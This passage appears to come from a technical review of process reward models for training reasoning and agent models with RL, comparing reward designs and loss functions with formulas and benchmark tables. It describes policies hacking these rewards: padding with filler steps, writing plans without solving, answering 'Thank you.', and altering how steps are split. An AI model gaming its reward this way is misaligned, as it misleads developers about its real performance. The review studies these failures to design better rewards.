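Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the gap is six problems on AIME 2024 and one on AIME 2025. The 23-problem gap on MATH-500 is stronger evidence, and answer checking did better on all six tests. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) measured 71.8% on MATH-500 and 13.3% on AIME 2024 for the same model before any RL, so training with the step classifier seems not to have improved it.

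The cross-entropy loss can't be the only cause, because a reward model trained on the same data with Li and Li's ranking loss led to the same kind of hacking, with scores of 72.0% on MATH-500 and 13.3% on AIME 2024.

Zhang and colleagues also tried using the logarithm of each classifier score as the reward. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so adding filler now lowers the total reward. Twenty steps at 0.9 total −2.11, while five steps at 0.95 total −0.26. But every other step lowers the total too, so the policy can increase its reward by writing as little as possible. Response length collapsed, and the policy scored 71.4% on MATH-500 and 16.6% on AIME 2024.

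The problem also occurs in diffusion language models, which produce text by repeatedly refining a draft rather than writing from left to right. *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (2025) describes a PRM's score rising steadily during training while accuracy on MATH fell.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had already decided against PRMs for its reasoning model R1. In its January 2025 report on R1, the company listed them among its unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons:

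- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
- A PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes resources and complicates the training process.

DeepSeek still thought PRMs were good at ranking finished solutions and guiding search, but found their benefits too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale RL. It published no measurements of the failed attempt, so the experiments by Gao's and Zhang's teams are better evidence of reward hacking, though they used much smaller models.

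### Limiting what a solution can earn

Gao and colleagues proposed two changes that keep the classifier but remove the reward for length. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score $p_k$ and sets any positive result to zero:

$$r_k = \min(p_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0, and one that scores 0.3 gets −0.6. Extra steps can no longer raise the total reward.

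The second change, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current one:

$$r_k = p_k - p_{k+1}$$

The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets none because the answer check covers it. Adding up these rewards from step $k$ onwards cancels the later scores and leaves only $p_k$. Each step except the last therefore receives credit for its own score plus the reward for a right answer.

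Delta alone does not quite remove the incentive to add filler. The last step receives no reward from the classifier, so writing one more harmless step still yields slightly more reward than finishing. Applying Clip first largely fixes this, because a harmless step then usually receives zero reward.

Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, but the step scores then added little to accuracy. In the MATH experiment, accuracy was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both, compared with 30.6% when only right answers were rewarded. Across six models, adding step scores with both changes to the right-answer reward changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 points when the policy always chose its most likely next token, and raised it by 0.4 to 1.8 points with random sampling.

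Cheng and colleagues blame the sum itself and replace it with a minimum. Their method, PURE, is based on the common practice of ranking finished solutions by their lowest step score. If $w$ is the lowest-scoring step, the return is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_H) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

To get this return from ordinary RL code, they give each score a weight that is larger for lower scores:

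$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

They set the temperature $T$ to 0.1, which puts nearly all the weight on a step that scores well below the rest. Adding up the weighted scores then gives approximately the minimum. Their classifier can give negative scores to wrong steps, as in this invented example:

| Step | Score | Return with a sum | Return with PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
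| 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

Summing the step scores gives even the wrong step a positive return, because the step after it scores well, whereas PURE gives a negative return to the wrong step and every step before it.

Human step labels do not prevent training from collapsing when the reward is the sum of step scores. Cheng and colleagues trained their classifier on PRM800K, which has human labels. It was slightly better at finding errors than the earlier PRM800K classifier, with an F1 of 57.5 on ProcessBench. Training on the sum of its scores still collapsed after 25 updates, even when the policy also got answer checks on a tenth of the problems. By update 80, average accuracy on five tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

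In these runs, the policy learned to write plans without solving the problems. One response to a problem about evaluating a trigonometric sum lists seven headings, such as "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value", and describes each stage without calculating anything. General plans are hard to get wrong, so they score well, whereas calculations risk a negative score.

Using the minimum instead of the sum worked much better. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests. For the last column, the policy trained on step scores for all 8,000 problems, plus answer checks for about 800 of them.

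| Model | Before RL | Answer checks only | Step scores only (PURE) | Step scores plus some answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Training with step scores also needed only about 30% as many updates as answer checking to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. Most of the lead behind the 53.3 comes from AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems, so the result is less impressive than it looks. On the other four tests, the combined reward beats answer checking by an average of 0.6 points for the model that scored 53.3. For the other two models, its lead on those four tests is more than three points.

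These figures come from the best checkpoint saved during each run, which matters for the policies trained on step scores alone because all of them eventually hacked the reward. In the run that Cheng and colleagues plot, the reward rose sharply after 270 updates while accuracy fell. The policy had begun to answer problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Without an answer key, a developer would have had no sure way to stop training before this happened.

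Using the lowest step score as the reward encourages this kind of hacking, because a solution with fewer steps has fewer chances to get a low score. The step "Thank you." contains no mathematical error, and the classifier only reads the text so far, so it can't tell that no solution follows. Cheng and colleagues recommend adding some answer checks and suggest that a generative PRM might also help.

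Answer checks can also reward bad responses. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a run that combined them with an answer check, training collapsed within five updates. The collapse began when some long, repetitive responses happened to contain the right answer. The answer check rewarded them, and the classifier did not penalize the repetition because its training data contained no similar examples.

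A policy can also exploit the way a solution is divided into steps. Cheng and colleagues used blank lines to separate steps, and at one point tried a baseline that penalised responses with more steps. The policy stopped writing blank lines, so the classifier scored each solution as one long step.

### Using only the position of the first error

PURE makes the correct steps before an error less likely, as well as the error itself. VPPO, the method in *Save the Good Prefix*, rewards those correct steps instead. It uses the classifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, only to find the first error in solutions with wrong answers. It counts the first step that scores below 0.8 as the error and otherwise ignores the size of the scores. The paper chose this cut-off using ProcessBench, so VPPO relies on the skill that the benchmark measures, finding first errors.

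For each problem, the policy writes a group of $G$ solutions. Every token then gets a value:

$$A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if solution } i \text{ has the right answer} \\ \alpha & \text{if the answer is wrong and token } t \text{ is in the rewarded prefix} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The team set $\alpha$ to 0.5. To get each token's advantage, VPPO averages the values within each solution, then averages across the group, and subtracts the result:

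$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = A_{i,t} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\bar{A}_j$$

Suppose one of four solutions is right, and the rewarded prefixes make up 40%, 20% and 0% of the other three. The solutions' average rewards are 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the group average is 0.325. Tokens in the right solution get an advantage of 0.675, those in the rewarded prefixes get 0.175, and the remaining tokens get −0.325.

If all four solutions fail, with sound prefixes of 40%, 20%, 20% and none, the group average is 0.1, so the prefixes get 0.4 and everything else gets −0.1. A model rewarded only for right answers would learn nothing from this problem. If three solutions succeed and the fourth has a 40% sound prefix, the group average is 0.8 and that prefix gets −0.3. Stronger models often have high success rates, so for them the team sets negative advantages on prefixes to zero.

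The policy also learned to exploit VPPO's reward for everything before the first error, by splitting its reasoning into more and more steps. If a long step contains an error near the end, none of its text earns a reward, but splitting it into short steps moves most of that text into the rewarded prefix. The team countered this by not rewarding the last tokens of each prefix, removing as many as there are in the problem's prompt. This greatly reduced the number of steps, but the team acknowledges that this length is a rule of thumb.

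The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics tests, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Model | Right answers only (GRPO) | Average step score added | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B (non-thinking) | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

VPPO gains 1.4 to 1.9 points over GRPO. Adding the average step score to the reward made all three models worse. Harmless steps can still raise an average, even though it doesn't grow automatically with length. Another method tested rewards failed solutions according to the fraction of steps before the first error. It applies the same advantage to every token in a solution, including the wrong ones, and averaged 32.4, 35.0 and 43.1. This suggests that much of VPPO's benefit comes from treating the text before and after the error differently.

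The team argues for rewarding prefixes because failed solutions often contain useful work. Of 3,000 failed solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and the sound prefix made up 34% of the solution on average. The team also found eight AIME 2025 problems on which the policy failed 32 times in a row but succeeded at least once when it continued from one of its own sound prefixes. However, the policy had 32 new attempts from each prefix, or up to 1,024 per problem, so some of these successes may just reflect the extra attempts.

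### Yes-or-no judgements that helped agents

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, report much larger gains from step judgements. Their method, DM-PRM, trains agents using a decision model, a general-purpose model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. They ask it whether each action made progress towards completing the task. They use the decision model as it is, without training it on step labels.

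If $p_{i,k}$ is the probability of "yes" for step $k$ of attempt $i$, the credit for that step is

$$c_{i,k} = \frac{p_{i,k} - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\, 0.1)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all the steps in a group of attempts at the same task. They multiply this credit by a weight and add it to the advantage that the RL method has already calculated from the outcome.

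The experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on the household tasks in ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. In ALFWorld, the success rate was 66.3% with GRPO and 90.0% with DM-PRM. In rooms the agent had not seen in training, the rates were 63.7% and 92.9%. In WebShop, they were 59.1% and 72.2%. Most of the WebShop test goals also appeared in training, but DM-PRM still outperformed GRPO on a separate set of goals that did not.

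This setup differs from the failed runs in mathematics in several ways. Each action gets credit only for its own score, as with Delta, so later filler can't add to its return. Subtracting the mean gives below-average steps negative credit. The environment defines what counts as a step and allows at most 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop, so the policy can't gain by splitting its text into more steps. The decision model also reads a log that ends with whether the attempt succeeded, whereas a step classifier can't use text after the step it is scoring.

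What the step scores measure also matters. Fan and colleagues replaced the decision model with a simple rule that gave 0 to actions that were invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 to everything else. Like a correct/incorrect label, this rule accepts any step without an obvious fault. They kept the same credit formula and trained each agent once for 60 updates. In ALFWorld, the agent trained with the rule succeeded 11.4% of the time, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM. It had learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task.

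Asking about progress was not enough in WebShop, however. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so in the first round of training the decision model gave purchases an average score of only 0.08, compared with 0.46 for searches. With the formula above, the agent learned to browse more and buy less, much as Cheng and colleagues' policy learned to plan without solving. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each action only with others of the same kind, such as purchases with purchases. The outcome reward then determines how often the agent should buy or search.

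Some of the evidence for step judgements in agent training is weaker. When Jung and colleagues used the judge's scores directly as credit, the gains over GRPO were much smaller. Fan and colleagues tested one small policy in two environments that both make useless actions easy to recognise. ALFWorld, for example, returns "Nothing happens" when an action has no effect. There is no such feedback for a pointless line in a written proof, so a judge would have to recognise the lack of progress from the mathematics alone.

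## Training objectives that tie the steps together

Most remedies for reward hacking leave the classifier as it is and change how its scores determine the policy's reward. Some researchers have instead changed the classifier's training loss, so that each step's score has to be consistent with the scores of the steps around it. Li and Li proposed a ranking loss in October 2024, and Zhang and colleagues proposed a conditional loss in *Linking Process to Outcome* in September 2025. Both papers compare their loss with a plain step classifier, and other teams have since rerun both methods.

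### Ranking right steps above wrong ones

Li and Li's Process Q-value Model (PQM) gives each step a score, its Q-value, which represents the log-odds that an ideal policy will reach the right answer after that step. Li and Li work out how the Q-values of a solution's steps should rank and train the model to reproduce that ranking, without estimating the probabilities from rollouts.

The order rests on an assumption about the ideal policy. After a correct prefix, its next step is much more likely to be correct than wrong, and it reaches the right answer more often from a correct prefix than from a wrong one. Suppose it succeeds 80% of the time from a correct prefix and 10% of the time from a wrong one, and that 10% of its steps after a correct prefix are wrong. One step earlier, its chance of success was

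$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73$$

A correct step raises the chance from 0.73 to 0.80 because the policy has got past one opportunity to make a mistake. If the policy repairs a wrong prefix 5% of the time, its chance from that prefix is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135 before the next step, and another wrong step lowers it to 0.10.

Applying the argument to every pair of steps gives the theorem that Q-values rise from one correct step to the next and fall from one wrong step to the next. The first correct step has a higher Q-value than the bare problem, and the first wrong step has a far lower one.

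The proof treats all correct prefixes of the same length as equally promising, but in practice they differ. In the factoring problem from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the remark that factoring can be tricky and the Sophie Germain identity are both correct, so the theorem requires the score to rise by some unspecified amount after each. By the formula above, the remark shouldn't raise the score at all, because a step that can't go wrong doesn't change the chance of success. A fixed order therefore doesn't measure a step's importance, although Li and Li criticized classification partly for neglecting it.

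In Li and Li's rollouts from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the average success rate rose with each additional correct step and generally fell with each additional wrong one. These are averages by position, so they don't show how often this pattern holds within a single solution.

The loss puts each correct step in competition with the correct steps before it and with all the wrong steps:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t=0}^{|C|}\log\frac{e^{Q_{c_t}}}{\sum_{q=0}^{t}e^{Q_{c_q}}+\sum_{w\in W}e^{Q_w+\zeta}}$$

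Here $C$ is the set of correct steps, numbered in order as $c_1, c_2, \dots$, and $W$ is the set of wrong steps. The extra item $c_0$ stands for the bare problem, whose score Li and Li fix at 0. The margin $\zeta$ is a constant added to the score of every wrong step, so that a correct step has to score well above the wrong ones.

Suppose two correct steps score 0.5 and 1.0 and a wrong step scores −2. Without a margin, the fraction for the second correct step is 0.49. The wrong step contributes only about 2% of the denominator, so training barely changes its score. With a margin of 4, the wrong step counts as if it scored 2. The fraction drops to 0.21, the wrong step makes up 58% of the denominator, and training lowers its score much more strongly. The gradient for one step depends on the scores of the others, unlike with cross-entropy.

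Li and Li prove that their framework reduces to classification when the policy never fails from a correct prefix and never recovers from a wrong one. All correct steps then have the same value, as the classifier's equal labels imply, so a loss that imposes a rising order on their scores is wrong.

### How much the ranking loss helped

Li and Li trained a classifier and PQM from the same 7-billion-parameter model on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, and ranked solutions by their lowest step score. The table gives each model's accuracy on MATH-500 when selecting from 128 solutions per problem.

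| Policy | Single attempt | ORM | Step classifier | PQM, margin 2 | PQM, margin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 24.4% | 38.2% | 42.0% | 41.2% | 44.6% |
| MuggleMath-13B | 18.4% | 28.2% | 37.0% | 35.0% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 37.4% | 43.2% | 39.8% | 51.4% | 47.8% |

The rise from 39.8% to 51.4% that the paper highlights comes from the most favourable combination of policy and margin. With the same margin of 2, PQM does worse than the classifier on the other two policies. With a margin of 4, it outperforms the classifier on all three, by 2.6, 2.0 and 8.0 points.

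The classifier also did unusually badly on the Llama solutions. Its accuracy fell from 43.6% with 8 samples to 39.8% with 128, barely better than a single attempt. PQM led by only 4 points with 8 samples. Avoiding the classifier's decline is an advantage, but much of PQM's 11.6-point lead with 128 samples comes from how badly this one classifier scored solutions from one policy.

PQM's gains on the other tests were moderate. On GSM-Plus, a collection of varied word problems, it gained between 1.2 and 4.3 points with 128 samples. In beam search on MATH-500, it raised accuracy from 26.4% to 31.6% with one policy and from 24.2% to 29.2% with another.

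Other training choices mattered more than the loss. When Li and Li trained PQM from six base models, accuracy on the MetaMath solutions ranged from 33.2% to 47.6%. With only half the training data, the classifier and PQM scored 19.8% and 19.4% on the same solutions, below the 24.4% from a single attempt. A gap of two or three points is hard to interpret when results are this sensitive to the base model and the amount of data.

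Much of PQM's advantage over the classifier seems to come from the margin. In experiments on a slightly smaller training set, PQM without a margin scored 36.4%, 28.0% and 46.6% on the three policies, the first two well below the classifier's scores. Yet the margin only widens the gap between right and wrong steps, a distinction the classifier already learns. Li and Li never tried a margin without the rising order among correct steps, so they have no direct evidence that the order helps. They do point out that accuracy fell when a margin of 16 outweighed the order.

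Ranking the later wrong steps among themselves, in line with the theorem, lowered best-of-N accuracy on all three sets of solutions. With a margin of 4, accuracy fell from 44.6% to 40.2%, from 37.4% to 34.8% and from 48.2% to 46.0%. Li and Li blame the training data, in which every step after the first error is marked wrong without being checked. They also tried keeping only the first wrong step in the ranking, which lowered accuracy on the MetaMath solutions (to 40.8%) but raised it slightly on the other two. In beam search, ranking the later wrong steps changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction.

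### The chance that each step is the first error

Zhang and colleagues call their method Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM). Let $J$ be the position of the first error. CRM predicts, for each step,

$$h(t) = P(J = t \mid J \geq t)$$

This is the chance that step $t$ is wrong if every earlier step was right, or one minus the score of a classifier whose labels stop at the first error. Zhang and colleagues define an error by its consequences, as a point after which the solution can no longer yield the right answer. That definition suits Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, but it rules out recovery from the start. The chance that a solution is still sound after step $t$ is the product

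$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\big(1-h(k)\big)$$

To turn this into a reward for each step, they use potential-based reward shaping, a technique from RL. The designer picks a function of the current state, called a potential, and rewards each action for the change it makes in that function. With $\log S(t)$ as the potential, the reward is

$$r_t = \log S(t) - \log S(t-1) = \log\big(1-h(t)\big)$$

If three steps have a 2%, 5% and 60% chance of being the first error, their rewards are −0.02, −0.05 and −0.92. The total, −0.99, is the logarithm of 0.37, the chance that the whole solution is sound. No step's reward can be positive, so adding unnecessary steps can't raise a solution's total.

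Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem that reward shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. But the theorem compares a shaped reward with an original one, and their main RL experiment has no original reward because nothing checks the answers. The policy just maximises the PRM's estimate that its solution is sound, and the theorem doesn't rule out a policy that exploits any flaws in that estimate.

The training loss has three terms. For a solution with $H$ steps, they are:

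| When the term applies | Term | Part of cross-entropy stopped at the first error? |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | $-\log S(H)$ | Yes |
| The answer is wrong, with the first error at step $j$ | $-\log\big[h(j)\prod_{t<j}(1-h(t))\big]$ | Yes |
| The answer is wrong | $-\log\big(1-S(H)\big)$ | No |

Only the last term is new. It penalises the model for believing that a failed solution is sound, without regard to where the error is. Its gradient with respect to the logit of $h(t)$ is

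$$-\frac{S(H)}{1-S(H)}\,h(t)$$

Because $S(H)$ contains every step's score, this term ties the steps together. It raises the predicted chance of error at every step of a failed solution, including the sound steps before the error and the unlabelled steps after it. On the sound steps, the second term lowers that chance with strength $h(t)$. The new term is therefore stronger whenever $S(H)$ is above 0.5. If the model rates a flawed solution as very likely correct, training at first raises the predicted chance of error on the sound steps too.

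The new term also distorts the probabilities. The location term already implies that an error occurred, so the new term counts each failure a second time. If half of a set of indistinguishable solutions fail, the loss is lowest when $S(H)$ is 1/3 rather than 1/2. The loss therefore makes the estimated probabilities of success too low, even though Zhang and colleagues present consistent probabilities as a main advantage of CRM. The ranking of solutions may be unaffected, since the distortion preserves order in simple cases like this one.

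### Conditional training against ranking and classification

Zhang and colleagues retrained the classifier and PQM on the same Math-Shepherd data as CRM. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, with 128 solutions per problem for best-of-N and a budget of 100 for beam search.

| Test | Base of the reward model | Classifier | PQM | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solutions | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 54.6 | 55.8 | 56.6 |
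| Best-of-N, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solutions | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.6 | 48.4 | 50.6 |
| Best-of-N, MetaMath-Mistral-7B solutions | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 38.0 | 40.4 | 41.6 |
| Beam search | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 58.0 | 58.8 | 63.0 |
| Beam search | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 60.1 | 61.1 | 64.1 |
| Beam search | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 41.3 | 41.0 |

The classifier and PQM score nearly the same in best-of-N. The 1.2-point gap in the first row is six problems out of 500. On the MetaMath solutions, PQM leads by 2.4 points, close to the 2.6 that Li and Li found with the same policy. The rerun supports a small benefit from ranking. None of its gains come close to the 11.6-point gain, but it didn't include solutions by Llama-3-70B.

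A second rerun, in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (June 2026), tested locating errors and choosing among solutions separately. With the same 7-billion-parameter base, PQM was much better than the classifier at locating errors, with an average F1 on ProcessBench of 38.1 against 27.8. The gap was similar with a 3-billion-parameter base, at 30.2 against 21.8. PQM was slightly worse at choosing among solutions by three policies, at 52.0% against 53.8%. These results are some of the best evidence that the objective matters, because both models learned from labels in the same dataset. However, part of the gain in locating errors may come from cut-offs, which in the worked equation made the classifier flag the dropped minus sign two steps late.

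CRM's lead over the classifier is small in best-of-N and larger in beam search, where it reaches 4 or 5 points with the Qwen models. On GSM-Plus, the classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B slightly beat CRM with 128 samples, 68.9% to 68.5%. Outside mathematics, CRM was trained on VersaPRM's data and chose among 64 answers to each question in biology, business, health, history and physics. It averaged 65.8%, compared with 63.9% for PQM and 62.3% for the classifier.

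Two differences besides the new loss term could explain these leads. The classifier and PQM ranked solutions by their lowest step score, while CRM used the product $S(H)$. The classifier may also have been trained on labels for steps after the first error, which CRM's location term doesn't use. The paper doesn't state how the classifier's training treated those steps, but it counts a solution's final step as part of the training data, which suggests that they were included. A fairer baseline would be CRM without the new term, which is a classifier whose labels stop at the first error and which ranks solutions by the product of its step scores.

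Zhang and colleagues varied the share of failed solutions labeled with the location of their first error, using the Qwen2.5-3B reward model. With no locations labeled, best-of-128 accuracy was 38.2%, below the 49.2% of an ordinary ORM. With 10%, 50% and 100% of failed solutions labeled, it was 47.6%, 55.0% and 56.6%. CRM clearly needs the location term, but cross-entropy has that term too, so this ablation also leaves open whether CRM's differences from cross-entropy improve accuracy.

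The CRM paper keeps the new term throughout, explaining that removing it would reduce the number of training samples. But when every failed solution has a located error, removing the term loses no samples, because the location term already covers all of them. The plain classifier also nearly matched CRM when both were trained on a tenth of the step labels, scoring 47.4% against 47.6%.

### Training a policy without answer checks

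Zhang and colleagues used CRM to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RL, without access to correct answers. The classifier and PQM led to reward hacking in the same set-up. The table compares CRM with answer checking and with PURE, which uses the lowest step score as the reward.

| Test | PURE, no answer checks | CRM, no answer checks | Answer checks only | CRM plus answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 76.0% | 77.8% | 76.2% | 80.4% |
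| Minerva Math | 30.8% | 40.0% | 38.6% | 43.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 36.7% | 39.3% | 38.0% | 42.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 26.6% | 43.3% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 23.3% | 16.6% | 26.6% |
| AMC 2023 | 70.0% | 67.5% | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The 43.3% on AIME 2024 is 13 of 30 problems. The policy solved only 10 when it also got answer checks, but that drop is more likely noise than harm from correct feedback. On the three larger tests, CRM alone beat answer checking by 1.3 to 1.6 points. The safer conclusion is that CRM roughly matched answer checking, which is still impressive for a reward computed without the answer. The CRM policy's repetition score also stayed low, while the other two policies' scores approached the maximum.

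It's less clear why CRM avoided the hacking. Its reward has the same form as the logarithm of a classifier's score, yet using that logarithm as the reward made responses collapse in length. If the classifier's labels marked every step after an error as wrong, adding the logarithms would penalize the same suspected error repeatedly and push the model more strongly toward short responses. The new loss term might matter too, but Zhang and colleagues tested neither explanation.

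The CRM paper attributes the method's stability partly to the logarithm, because a version that used $1-h(t)$ as the reward also failed. However, that version and the log-classifier have identical scores on four of the six tests, including 71.4% on MATH-500, and the untrained model scores about the same. Both sets of scores may therefore come from checkpoints close to the start of training. If so, they show that the runs failed but not how the two rewards compare.

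Gan and colleagues later trained CRM themselves, on a fifth of PRM800K. CRM chose a correct MATH-500 solution 72.1% of the time, averaged over six policies and several sample sizes, compared with 69.1% for a plain classifier. The team ranked solutions by the last step's score, which can put a classifier at a disadvantage if its labels stop at the first error, so the ranking rule may account for some of CRM's lead.

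In their RL experiment, a version of CRM with extra final-answer labels averaged 61.1% on six tests, below the 63.0% from answer checking alone. The experiment used step scores only when all the policy's attempts at a problem had failed, and it used the raw scores rather than CRM's logarithmic reward. The result suggests that CRM's success in RL depends on details like these, though it doesn't refute the original result.

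### Inferring the first error without step labels

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* models the first error using only final answers. It gives each prefix a probability $p_t$ of containing an error and treats a solution as wrong if any prefix contains one. The obvious training method, which takes the highest $p_t$ as the prediction for the whole solution, produced an ORM in practice. Because the last prefix contains the whole solution, the model learned to judge only that prefix and gave meaningless scores to the rest.

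The paper replaces the maximum with a weighted average that favours the higher probabilities:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_k e^{p_k/\alpha}}$$

A small $\alpha$ brings this close to the maximum, and a large one close to a plain average. For a failed four-step solution with $\alpha = 1$, if the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the last prefix and 0.1 to the others, the prediction is 0.44. If it also assigns 0.9 to the third prefix, the prediction rises to 0.65 and the loss falls. Training therefore rewards the model for flagging an error early. Flagging every prefix doesn't work, because sound prefixes also occur in solutions that succeed, where high probabilities increase the loss.

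Without using rollouts, this model averaged an F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench and 55.2% in best-of-N, compared with 27.8 and 53.8% for a classifier trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. The comparison slightly favours this model because the paper chose $\alpha$ on one of the four ProcessBench collections. In another test, on solutions from PRM800K, the method nearly matched a classifier trained on the human step labels. The whole-solution labels in that test came from the human annotations, so a solution that reached the right answer by luck counted as wrong. Labels based only on final answers would have been noisier.

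Gadetsky and colleagues removed the final answers too. Their PRM learns to place the first error where a general language model rates it most plausible. The language model scores a batch of solutions together, so guesses about earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. This meant guessing the same position for every solution could get a spuriously high score, which they had to correct for. The trained PRM averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 37 for the same language model scoring one solution at a time.

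They also trained a supervised PRM with the same design on the same solutions, using PRM800K's human labels and the likelihood of the first error. The two PRMs scored within 0.1 points of each other at choosing among eight solutions. In RL with PURE's reward and no answer checks, however, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the supervised PRM collapsed within 50 iterations. Training with the unsupervised PRM lasted the whole run and brought the policy to 82.9% on MATH-500, compared with 80.1% for answer checks alone. With the general Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, both PRMs eventually led to reward hacking.

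Gadetsky and colleagues have not fully explained the difference. Both PRMs define the same kind of distribution over the first error, so that structure evidently does not prevent reward hacking. This also matters for CRM, because two of its three loss terms are the likelihood under that kind of distribution.

### Passing information between steps

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (April 2026) ties scores together at the level of tokens. It starts from a standard reward model for chat assistants, which learns from pairs of responses to give the preferred one a higher final score. Nothing in that training controls the scores along the way. The paper adds two penalties, where $r_k$ is the score after token $k$ and $r_K$ is the final score:

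$$\sum_{k<K}(r_k - r_K)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k<K}(r_k - r_{k+1})^2$$

Training treats the later score in each bracket as a fixed target and adjusts only the earlier one. The first penalty trains each score to predict the final score, and the second trains it to predict the next score. With a 32-billion-parameter model, these penalties raised the accuracy of picking the better response from 60.1% to 88.9% when the model was given only the first half of each response, without reducing accuracy on full responses. In one example, a response listed the Fibonacci numbers but wrote 10 instead of 8. The score dropped sharply at the 10, then partly recovered over the later numbers, which were correct.

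A version trained on mathematics with only final-answer labels averaged 44.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 43.2 for the best rival trained on outcomes. The paper also lists a score of 78.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, but that classifier was trained on step labels and has nine times as many parameters. The comparison includes no classifier of the same size trained on the same data, so it can't show what the penalties add. The penalties also train the model to forecast the outcome, so a mistake that the policy usually corrects should lower the score only slightly.

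Gan and colleagues allow for such corrections explicitly. Their method, Reasoning State Propagation (RSP), gives each step two probabilities. The break probability $a_t$ is the chance that the step spoils a sound solution, and the repair probability $b_t$ is the chance that it fixes a flawed one. If $g_t$ is the probability that the solution has no unresolved error after step $t$, then

$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-a_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,b_t$$

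Suppose a dropped minus sign has lowered $g$ to 0.2, and the next step explicitly corrects the error. With a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.8, $g$ rises to 0.83. With a repair probability of zero, it falls to 0.19. Setting every repair probability $b_t$ to zero reduces $g_t$ to the product $S(t)$ from CRM, so RSP extends the first-error model to solutions that recover from errors.

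The chain also lets final-answer labels train earlier steps, because the last $g$ depends on every break and repair before it. Gan and colleagues used this to combine step-labelled solutions with a larger set labelled only by outcome. Some of their baselines, including the plain classifier, were trained without the outcome data, so RSP's gains over them are hard to interpret. A plain classifier that also learned to predict the outcome at the last step is a closer comparison, because it had both kinds of label. The table lists it alongside the ablations of RSP. Best-of-N scores are averaged over six policies, beam search scores over MATH-500 and a set of Chinese exam problems, and RL scores over six tests.

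| Model | Best-of-N | Beam search | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, step labels only | 69.1 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| RSP, step labels only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| Plain classifier, step and outcome labels | 73.6 | 69.3 | 63.1 |
| RSP without repair, step and outcome labels | 73.6 | 68.9 | 63.2 |
| RSP, step and outcome labels | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.4 |

Adding outcome labels to the plain classifier improved it by 4.5, 12.7 and 4.1 points. Switching from that classifier to full RSP added another 0.8, 2.9 and 2.3 points. More than half of the 2.3-point gain comes from AIME, the smallest of the six tests. Without repair, RSP is no better than the classifier with the same labels, so linking the steps helped here only when the model could represent recovery from an error.

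The repair probabilities had little direct supervision because PRM800K has no labelled repairs. The model had to infer repairs from solutions labelled only by their answers. To check what the model had learned, Gan and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to classify about 10,000 pairs of consecutive steps. Repair scores were generally higher for pairs classified as real corrections than for pairs where the error persisted.
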